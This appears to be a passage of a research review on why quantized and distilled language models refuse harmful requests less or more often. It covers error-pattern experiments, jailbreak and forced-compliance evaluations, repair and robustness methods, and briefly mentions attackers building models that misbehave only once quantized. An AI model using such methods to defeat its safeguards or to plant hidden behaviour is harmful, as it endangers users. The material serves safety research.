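Audits of quantized models have produced conflicting results even for the same model at the same number of bits. Kaya offers a way to investigate this by treating rounding as one of many ways to disturb a model's weights by a given amount. A build might refuse less because any disturbance of that size would have this effect, or because of the particular errors its quantizer made. Researchers have also suggested other causes, each of which leads to a different prediction.

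| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Lost capability: the model gets worse at everything, including refusing | The builds that predict text worst also change refusal the most |
| Size of the disturbance: refusal reacts to any change that large | Random changes of the same size move refusal in the same direction |
| The specific rounding error: the pattern of errors in that build matters | Random changes have no consistent effect, and reversing the errors reverses the shift |
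| Thin margins: some refusals barely beat the alternative | The changes fall mostly on borderline requests |
| Damage to the refusal direction: rounding weakens an internal signal for refusing | The signal is weaker in the builds that comply more |

More than one of these explanations can be right. For instance, thin margins could determine which replies change, while rounding errors determine the direction of each change.

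### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main build of each used 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Kaya pre-registered the study by writing down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they concern. These dated entries are in a private code repository, which protects less against later changes than a public registry does.

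The study used two settings. In the *forced start*, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to continue. This tests how readily a model stops refusing once its reply has begun to comply. In the *free start*, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled whether each reply did what the prompt asked. All replies used greedy decoding and stopped after 128 tokens.

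Kaya also made an 8-bit build of each model as a baseline, since 8-bit rounding barely changes a model's predictions on ordinary text. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical replies, but only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit builds' forced-start replies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts. The label changes went in both directions, so the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points. Kaya therefore judged the 4-bit builds by how far they shifted that rate compared with the 8-bit builds.

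*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports using such a baseline. In two models that make decisions instead of chatting, 4-bit formats changed at least 5 percentage points more decisions than restarting the software, changing the batch or switching serving programs did. The 8-bit builds also changed a few more decisions than a restart did, so an 8-bit baseline shows the effect of a very small change to the weights rather than no change.

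Kaya found these 4-bit shifts, in percentage points. A positive number means the 4-bit build complied more often than the original.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant in the main tests. When the start of the reply was written for it, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. Kaya then labelled 800 of these forced-start replies from the three models by hand, without seeing which build had written them. These labels gave a shift of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement with the judge was over replies that hit the 128-token limit soon after they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge tended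 to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself. Labels from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, gave a shift of 11.0 points. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size depends heavily on who or what labels the replies, and Kaya was the only human annotator.

Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way. It complied with 45.0% of the held-out jailbreaks at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, while its 8-bit build showed no significant change. The 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original, but it refused the plainly worded safe requests of XSTest about as often as before. It had become more likely to refuse jailbreak-style writing without getting better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not pre-registered the test with harmless jailbreak-style requests, so that part of the evidence is weaker.

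The shift also depended on how the reply began. When Kaya forced replies to the same jailbreaks to start with a generic agreeable opening, the difference between Llama-3.2-3B's two versions disappeared. For Qwen2.5-3B, the shift was largest with the strongly compliant openings and smaller with the generic one.

On a first set of 200 jailbreaks, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts Kaya had held back, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. An audit using only the first set would have reported a large loss of safety.

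### Lost capability explains the extreme cases

The builds that lost the most capability did not shift the most, which suggests that refusal does not simply degrade along with everything else. Kaya measured capability by how much probability each build gave to the original model's own replies to 200 harmless requests. MXFP4 lowered this probability the most in all three models, yet it changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour by only −0.7 points. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop of the three models but the largest free-start shift. Kaya ran no exam-style benchmark, so a different measure of capability might still match the shifts.

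General damage to the model is a better explanation at very low precision. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested whether quantized models still challenge stereotypes presented to them. The share of replies that challenged the stereotype changed by −1.1 to +4.4 points in builds with 8.5 to 4.0 bits per weight, but collapsed at 2.8 bits and below. This fits the earlier finding that 2-bit builds produce more gibberish as well as more unsafe replies.

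### Shuffled, mirrored and scaled errors

Kaya's main experiment separates the size of the rounding error from its pattern. If *W* is the original set of weights and *Ŵ* the restored set after rounding, the error is

$$E = \hat{W} - W$$

In the four-weight example from the previous section, the errors are 0, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, they lower the refusal token's score from 0.56 to 0.40, below the compliant token's 0.46. Other errors of the same overall size can have quite different effects:

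- **Mirrored errors** (*W* − *E*) have the opposite signs. They raise the refusal score by 0.16, to 0.72.
- **Shuffled errors** are the same numbers in another order. In the order −0.02, −0.04, 0 and +0.03, they raise the score by 0.02.
- **Gaussian errors** are random numbers from a bell curve, rescaled to the same overall size.
- **Scaled errors** (*W* + *aE*) keep the pattern and change the size. Half the error leaves the refusal score at 0.48, just ahead of the compliant token, and twice the error lowers it to 0.24.

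Kaya built full 16-bit models with each kind of error and repeated the two tests that had shown a shift. The results are again in points relative to the original.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
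| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Adding the real error to 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts, so they do not come from the software that handles 4-bit numbers. The shuffled and Gaussian builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither significantly different from zero. This is evidence that the size of the error alone does not determine how a model shifts. The mirrored builds shifted in the opposite direction from the real ones. Neither mirrored shift is significant alone, but the gap between the mirrored and real builds is. The shift also grew almost in proportion to the error.

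Perplexity checks may miss changes in safety behaviour. The half-size error changed Llama-3.2-3B's average log probability by only 0.005 per token, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect, but the model's jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 points.

The evidence that the specific rounding errors cause the shift is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift. This may be because shuffling preserves the average error in each group. In the four-weight example, that average alone would lower the refusal score by 0.075, also about half of the full effect. MXFP4 also made Llama-3.2-3B less compliant, by 16.0 points, even though its errors are almost uncorrelated with those of the default build. Llama-3.2-3B may therefore generally tend to comply less when rounded, in addition to the effect of each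 build's specific errors. Six random builds per model are too few to settle this.

Results with other quantizers confirm that the number of bits does not determine the shift. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, but a round-to-nearest build with the same 5.00 bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points. Kaya concludes that nothing in the study predicts which builds will shift, and that each build has to be compared with its original model.

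### Thin margins determine which replies change

The margin is the gap between the score of the option a model picks and the score of the runner-up. Rounding adds an error to that gap, and the decision flips if the error is large enough and has the right sign. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned this idea into a formula. If *m* is the original margin and *σ* the typical size of the error in it, then

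$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the refusal token leads by 0.10 and the typical error is 0.16, the chance of a flip is 27%. If it leads by 0.48, the chance is about 0.1%.

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score replies so that software can choose between them. Across eight such models, four 4-bit methods changed 1.1% to 12.3% of choices. At least 89% of these changes occurred where the original margin was less than twice the typical error. In the Qwen3 family, 24.9% of choices had margins this small in a model with 0.6 billion weights, compared with 7.0% in one with 8 billion. This is a plausible reason why quantization also harms small chat models more. But the formula is less reliable for models that write text. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6%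 of decisions would change, and 37.6% did.

Several studies of other behaviour also find that quantization mostly affects borderline decisions. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* examined 50 quantized models and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) looked at agents that call tools and found that only 0.18% of the quantized agents' failures were of a kind the original model did not already make. Before quantization, Gemma-4 invented nonexistent tools 649 times, while Qwen-3.6 did so only nine times. Quantization made Gemma-4 do so more often. The uncompressed model's failures are therefore a good place to start when choosing what to test in a compressed agent.

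For refusal, the evidence comes from *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026). According to Kaya, the paper compared real 4-bit errors with random noise, using the margin at the first token of the reply. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that flipped, as the margin explanation predicts. But more refusals flipped than the noise model predicted, which suggests that real rounding errors are not just random noise.

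Researchers disagree about how rounding changes the margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* and propose that quantization shrinks the margins instead of adding random noise to them. The shrinkage is roughly linear, according to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026). Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a pattern closer to noise. In 372 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of language models, the margins at close calls went down about as often as up. Shewale and colleagues did find shrinkage, but accounting for it did not help them predict new flips. Shrinkage alone also cannot change which option a model picks under greedy decoding, though it would matter more at higher temperatures.

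When margins are thin, random errors can also cause a net shift. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and rounding flips a tenth of its decisions at random. It loses nine refusals and gains one, so its refusal rate falls by 8 points. A model that refuses 50 of the 100 would lose five and gain five. Tests in which the original model refuses nearly everything are therefore likely to show losses, while tests on hard jailbreaks may show losses or gains. Shewale and colleagues give a similar reason why harmful flips outnumbered beneficial ones in their reward models: most of the original decisions were correct, so there were more correct ones to lose.

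This may also reconcile Kaya's results with those of Liu, Wu and colleagues in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026). They added random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the attack success rate rose at every noise level. The original model had answered only 10.7% of the harmful requests, so the rate had more room to rise than to fall. 4-bit rounding raised the rate to 21.0%, while mild noise raised it to only 14.7%, even though the noise worsened perplexity more. This agrees with Kaya's finding that the pattern of the errors matters, although Liu and colleagues did not match the size of the noise to that of the rounding errors.

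*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using ordinary web text. The methods made their largest errors on much the same inputs, with an average correlation of 0.82, so some inputs seem to be vulnerable whichever quantizer is used. For refusal, the margin between refusing and answering could make certain prompts vulnerable in every build, while each build's own errors determine which of the two the reply becomes.

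### The refusal direction survives, but does not predict behaviour

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in the space of these lists largely controls refusal. Moving the activations along this direction makes a refusal more likely, and removing the direction from the model produces an abliterated copy. Quantization could reduce refusal by distorting this direction or by moving the activations in the opposite direction.

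Quantization appears to leave the refusal direction almost unchanged. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the direction before and after 8-bit and AWQ quantization. Kaya reports that the cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the two directions are identical.

Kaya therefore measured how far along the original direction each build's activations lay just before the reply began. As the explanation predicts, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B had moved 0.80 units away from refusal in the forced start, and the mirrored build had moved slightly towards it. But a Gaussian build moved by 0.66 and MXFP4 by 0.61, and neither complied significantly more often. In the free start, the 4-bit build moved further, by 1.42, without a significant shift in behaviour. Doubling Llama-3.2-3B's error made it refuse the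 most, although its activations moved away from refusal. The measurement helps describe what rounding does inside a model, but it can't replace testing the replies.

Prosvirnin and colleagues tested whether quantized models still distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones internally. Before the reply began, they read off the words each layer was closest to producing and counted those that signal risk or refusal. Their score is the chance that a dangerous prompt produces more such words than a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 4 bits the score fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B and by less than 0.01 in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B.

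A parallel score for words that signal compliance moved more, shifting towards dangerous prompts by 0.04 to 0.05 in the three ordinary Qwen3 models. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' own behavioural test, however, the share of harmful replies stayed at 4.8% in Qwen3-4B and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B. These results do not show the growing compliance that they call the main vulnerability of quantized models. The internal change may be an early sign of a weakness that other attacks would expose, or it may have no practical effect.

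Location inside the model might matter more for a compressed KV cache. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes the collapse of refusal in such caches to overlap between the channels (positions in the list of activations) that carry refusal and those that hold unusually large values. As with weights, the large values cause the other values to be rounded in coarser steps. The proposed diagnostic needs only 20 prompts, but it applies to the cache, not the weights.

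### Why other audits found larger losses

Kaya's shifts are small compared with the losses of more than 50 points that Kadadekar found in some AWQ and GPTQ builds. The two studies' results differ even for the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B each lost more than 20 points of refusal, while Kaya's GPTQ build complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often and the AWQ build barely changed.

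The two researchers used different software and calibration text, though, so their builds contain different rounding errors even where the method has the same name. A quantizer can also fail. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was too broken to include, although the same program produced a sound build of Llama-3.2-3B.

The tests also differed. Kaya used jailbreaks that the original Llama-3.2-3B already answered 45% of the time, which left room for change in both directions. Kadadekar's largest figures count refusals, while Kaya used a judge to check whether the content did what the prompt requested. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the builds and how much from the tests until someone runs both tests on both sets of builds.

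### Patching a model after quantization

The simplest precaution is to use 8 bits, which takes about twice the memory of a 4-bit build. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. For people who need 4 bits, researchers have tried to repair the model after quantization, protect it during quantization, or train it to withstand rounding.

*Q-resafe* combines an audit with a repair method, both tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Three of the four quantization methods in the audit also fine-tune the model on sample text. These are the attack success rates for the Llama model, which started at 0.3%:

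| Method | 8-bit, harmless samples | 4-bit, harmless samples | 4-bit, harmful samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

The harmful set contained only ten examples, so anyone who quantizes a model this way should check the sample text. The table is weaker evidence that rounding causes the damage, because going from 8 to 4 bits added less than 2 points with harmless samples. This suggests most of the loss came from the fine-tuning.

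AWQ involves no fine-tuning. The researchers tested it with unusual decoding settings chosen to provoke unsafe replies, and the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama failed on 30% to 42% of requests. That range should be compared with the original model's 18% to 30% under the same settings, not with the 0.3% from the ordinary test.

The repair has four steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one. Label the original's reply as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected.
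2. Score every weight by multiplying it by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the probability of a reply. Select the highest-scoring weights, by default the top 60%.
3. Train the selected weights with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones.
4. Round the adjustments to the low-precision format, and select the weights again at intervals as training changes them.

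For a preferred reply *y₊* and a rejected reply *y₋*, the training minimizes

$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the patched model assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability before patching. The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. The loss falls as the patched model favours the original's replies more than it did before.

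With harmless training samples, the Q-resafe patch cut the 4-bit Llama model's attack success rate to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Updating all the weights cut the rate to 1.6% but took 2.1 hours. Updating only the top 20% of weights was quicker but left the rate at 13.9%. Ordinary DPO made two quantized versions about as safe as Q-resafe did, but took 3.8 and 9.6 hours. The patch was less effective at 2 bits, where the attack success rate was still 12.4%.

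Applying the patch requires access to the original model, or to another well-aligned model that can supply the preferred replies. The researchers used MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which rate answer quality, to check that the patched models remained useful. Neither benchmark is designed to detect over-refusal, so a deployer would have to test for it separately. Both models tested have about 7 billion weights and are several generations old.

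### Quantizing with safety in view

Alignment-aware quantization accounts for safety when rounding the model's weights, rather than repairing the model afterwards. Standard methods are designed to preserve the model's output on general text, which contains few refusals. Alignment-aware methods also take into account which weights matter for refusal.

Q-resafe includes a simple version for AWQ that requires no training. It finds the safety-critical weights in the original model, keeps them at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4. Under the unusual decoding settings, the Llama model then failed on 18% to 31% of requests, almost the same as the original. But keeping the default 60% of weights at 16 bits brings the average to 11.2 bits per weight, which takes more memory than an 8-bit build. Extra precision may not help if it does not target safety. In Kaya's results, a recipe that kept some layers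 at 6 bits did not remove Qwen2.5-3B's shift.

### Training for robustness to weight changes

A developer can also prepare a model for rounding before anyone quantizes it. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then added a short stage that tests the model under small random changes to its weights. If *f* is the safety training loss, *θ* the weights, *v* a random direction and *β* a small step size, each update uses the estimate

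$$g = \frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

The software disturbs the weights in one direction and then in the opposite one, compares the losses, and moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. Repeating this favours weights that stay safe when changed slightly, so a rounding error is less likely to make the model answer a request it should refuse. The researchers can restrict the updates to the layers where noise or rounding does the most damage.

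Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training, which cut the 4-bit model's attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 21.0% to 9.0%. The extra stage left that rate at 9.0% when it updated only the most sensitive layers, while a version that updated all layers reached 6.7%. On two other measures of the same replies, the layer-restricted version lowered the rate by a further 1.0 and 3.7 points. When the researchers also rounded the activations to 4 bits, it lowered the HarmBench rate from 14.7% to 12.3%.

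The extra stage needs little compute, adding 152 seconds to 1,147 seconds of safety training and using about a third as much GPU memory. The safety training itself slightly reduced general performance, raising perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4 and lowering average accuracy on eleven general tasks by about 1 point. Liu and colleagues report consistent results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They did not measure over-refusal in these tests, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

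Such training protects against accidental damage but not sabotage. Egashira and colleagues (2024, 2025) showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantized.

### Releasing the model in the format people will run

A developer can avoid later quantization by training and releasing the model at low precision. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the model learns to work with the rounding errors. The developer can then run safety tests on the same weights that users download. OpenAI released gpt-oss in MXFP4, so outsiders can run tests on those weights too.

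This approach requires access to the training process, has to be repeated for each format, and doesn't guarantee a safe result. LLM-QAT, a quantization-aware method in the table above, still had its attack success rate rise to 16.9% with harmless samples because it trained the model for general usefulness. The main advantage is that the developer can find a loss of safety before release and correct it with further safety training.

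Converting an ordinary model to the same format afterwards does not give it that advantage. When Kaya converted Qwen2.5-3B to MXFP4, 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts continued into an invented user message, which happened with no other build of the model. If a host converts a low-precision release to another format or quantizes its KV cache, the host is no longer serving exactly what the developer tested.

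## Does a distilled model keep its teacher's safety behaviour?

Unlike a quantized model, a distilled student learns its teacher's behaviour only from examples. These may be solved maths problems, with hardly any refusals among them. Researchers compare the student with its teacher to see whether the safety behaviour carried over, and with the same model before distillation to see whether the training weakened refusals it already had.

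### Three ways to copy a model

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them. If *q(yₜ)* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token at position *t*, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t)$$

This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher is a closed model behind an API. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train six smaller models on about 800,000 samples generated by its reasoning model R1.

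A developer who can see the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*, then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose that only three tokens can open the reply to a harmful request. "I" begins a refusal, and the other two begin a compliant answer:

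| Token | Teacher *p* | Student *q* | *p* ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.376 |
| "Sure" | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| "First" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.237 |

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Training therefore raises the student's probability for "I" towards 0.8 and lowers that for "Sure" towards 0.1. A single written refusal would show only that the teacher produced "I", not how likely the alternatives were.

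In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and the teacher scores it. A common score for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student in the example opens with "Sure", the score is ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39, and training makes that opening less likely. Opening with "I" scores ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which the teacher's replies might never contain. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the open model Qwen3-8B was trained partly this way, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher.

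### Why refusals can disappear

All three methods train the student only on the prompts in the data. If these are all maths problems, the request in the example never comes up, and nothing corrects the student's tendency to answer "Sure". The teacher may also have learned to refuse in a separate stage that the student skips. R1, for example, went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The R1 students had no reinforcement learning, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no documented safety training for them.

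Many students are chat models that already refuse harmful requests before distillation, and the further training can undo this. In *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on a larger model's worked solutions to reasoning problems. On 80 harmful requests, the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 55.0% to 16.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 47.5% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 71.3% to 45.0% for BLOOM-1.1B.

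Training on such puzzles may weaken refusals by teaching the student to start solving whatever the user asks, even though nothing in the puzzles encourages it to help criminals. Qi and colleagues found that refusals can depend largely on the first few tokens of a reply, so a habit of opening with a solution could be enough to prevent a refusal.

### Safe answers that made students less safe

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested adding refusals to the training data as a way to protect models against harmful requests in languages other than English. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, replied to 28,190 prompts from the XSafety collection, covering ten languages and 14 kinds of risk. The researchers then fine-tuned three open chat models on these replies with LoRA, which freezes the original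 weights and trains small matrices added to them.

They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid, where "invalid" means incoherent or irrelevant. On this test, o1-mini had an attack success rate of 3.1%. These are the students' rates:

| Student | Before distillation | Main run | Average of all runs | Trained on simple refusals only |
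|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% (4 runs) | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% (5 runs) | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% (5 runs) | 12.0% |

The runs used different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. The main Llama result came from the worst of four runs. In the other three, the attack success rate was 11.7% to 12.0%, slightly below the original model's, so distillation did not measurably change it. The share of safe replies in those three runs still fell from 77.3% to between 71% and 72%, because more replies were invalid. Qwen and Gemma became less safe in all five of their runs.

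Larger students also became less safe. The attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, but only from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. Training all the weights of Gemma-2-2B instead of using LoRA still raised its rate to 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause.

The exceptions by language were small. In the main run, Llama's attack success rate fell by 2 to 3 points in Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese, and Qwen's fell by 2 points in Arabic, a difference of only five to ten prompts in each case. Qwen's rate rose most in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, from a combined 8.0% to 14.1%. Before training, 87% of its Swahili replies were invalid. After training, its Swahili was more coherent and more of its replies were harmful, so some of the measured loss of safety came from the model becoming more capable in Swahili.

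Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to three causes, and their best evidence concerns the teacher's style. A judge model classed 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which are safe but discuss the sensitive topic in detail. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment but stressed that they could not be separated from a genocidal regime. The Gemma student had learned to discuss the topic but not to keep the teacher's balance, and it went on to list some of Hitler's ideas when asked the same question.

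To test this explanation, the researchers trained new students on the simple refusals alone. The last column of the table shows the results. Llama and Qwen became safer than before any distillation, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it had with the original training data. The smaller data set also meant less training, which could explain some of Gemma's improvement but not the other two models' gains. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the boundary replies, because the new data also left out the remaining 9.7% of o1-mini's replies, which fell into a category that includes compliance with harmful requests. A student trained only on refusals might also decline harmless requests, which MultiJail would not reveal.

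The other two proposed causes are that students magnify the teacher's rare failures, and that narrow training makes them forget what they learned earlier. There is some evidence of forgetting, as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama, from 60.6% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen. But when the researchers used only simple refusals, safety recovered while maths accuracy stayed low, so general forgetting cannot fully explain the lost refusals.

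Humans labelled 136 of 300 sampled replies unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the results. Matching token probabilities would not necessarily have worked better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite an anonymous concurrent study, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, which found that this method caused about 50% more damage than training on written answers.

### The effect of the chat template

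Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that using the template during distillation can weaken refusals considerably, even when the training data are harmless.

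The researchers distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families: Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. The students were already chat models with safety training. The researchers trained them on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers, using a loss that gave equal weight to those answers and to the KL divergence from the teacher. They trained each student once with the chat template and once with plain text, then tested every resulting model with the chat template, as in normal use.

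The four benchmarks all consist of harmful requests, and these are the attack success rates:

| Student | Version | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| | Plain-text distillation | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| | Chat-template distillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
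| | Plain-text distillation | 0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| | Chat-template distillation | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| | Plain-text distillation | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% |
| | Chat-template distillation | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% |

Distillation with the chat template raised the attack success rate in all twelve comparisons. With plain text, the students' rates stayed within about 3 points of the original models' rates, except for Llama on HarmBench. The size of the increase with the template depended heavily on the benchmark. The Gemma student's rate rose 4 points on AdvBench and 35 points on SORRY-Bench, so testing on AdvBench alone would have missed the larger increase.

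Fine-tuning without a teacher sometimes weakened safety about as much as distillation did. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the reference answers alone, using the chat template, its SORRY-Bench rate reached 53.2%, slightly higher than with distillation. Qwen's HarmBench rate was also about the same with or without a teacher. Llama's HarmBench rate, however, rose to 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have weakened its safety further.

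Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's template matters most, but their follow-up is better evidence that the teacher's and student's templates act together. When only one of the two models used the template, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 16.9% or 18.3%, close to the original model's 16.0%. The rate rose to 51.4% only when both used it. Llama's HarmBench results were less regular, since using plain text for both models gave a higher rate than using the template for either one alone.

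The template also changed the students internally. Quantization barely alters the refusal direction, but distillation with the chat template lowered the direction's cosine similarity to the original to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. Plain-text distillation kept the similarity at 0.97 or higher. This suggests that the template changes more than the students' choice of opening words.

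Distilling with plain text has two drawbacks. The students learned less, judging by how closely their answers to ordinary instructions matched reference answers. Gemma's score on this measure rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text and to 30.2 with the chat template. The protection also depends on whether people use the chat template when they run the student. Without it, the plain-text Gemma student had a SORRY-Bench rate of 41.0%, compared with 19.9% for the original model, and the plain-text Qwen student did even worse than the one distilled with the template. A company can enforce the template on its own service, but people who download the weights can leave it out.

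### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek's six students are a useful test outside the laboratory, because they are real products and their weights are public. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared each one with a chat model of the same size and family on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark. One part asks multiple-choice questions about risky content. The other asks risky questions and measures how often the model refuses and how often its reply is harmful. Each cell gives the chat model's result and then the student's:

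| Student | Recognizes risky content | Refuses | Gives a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0% → 1.3% |
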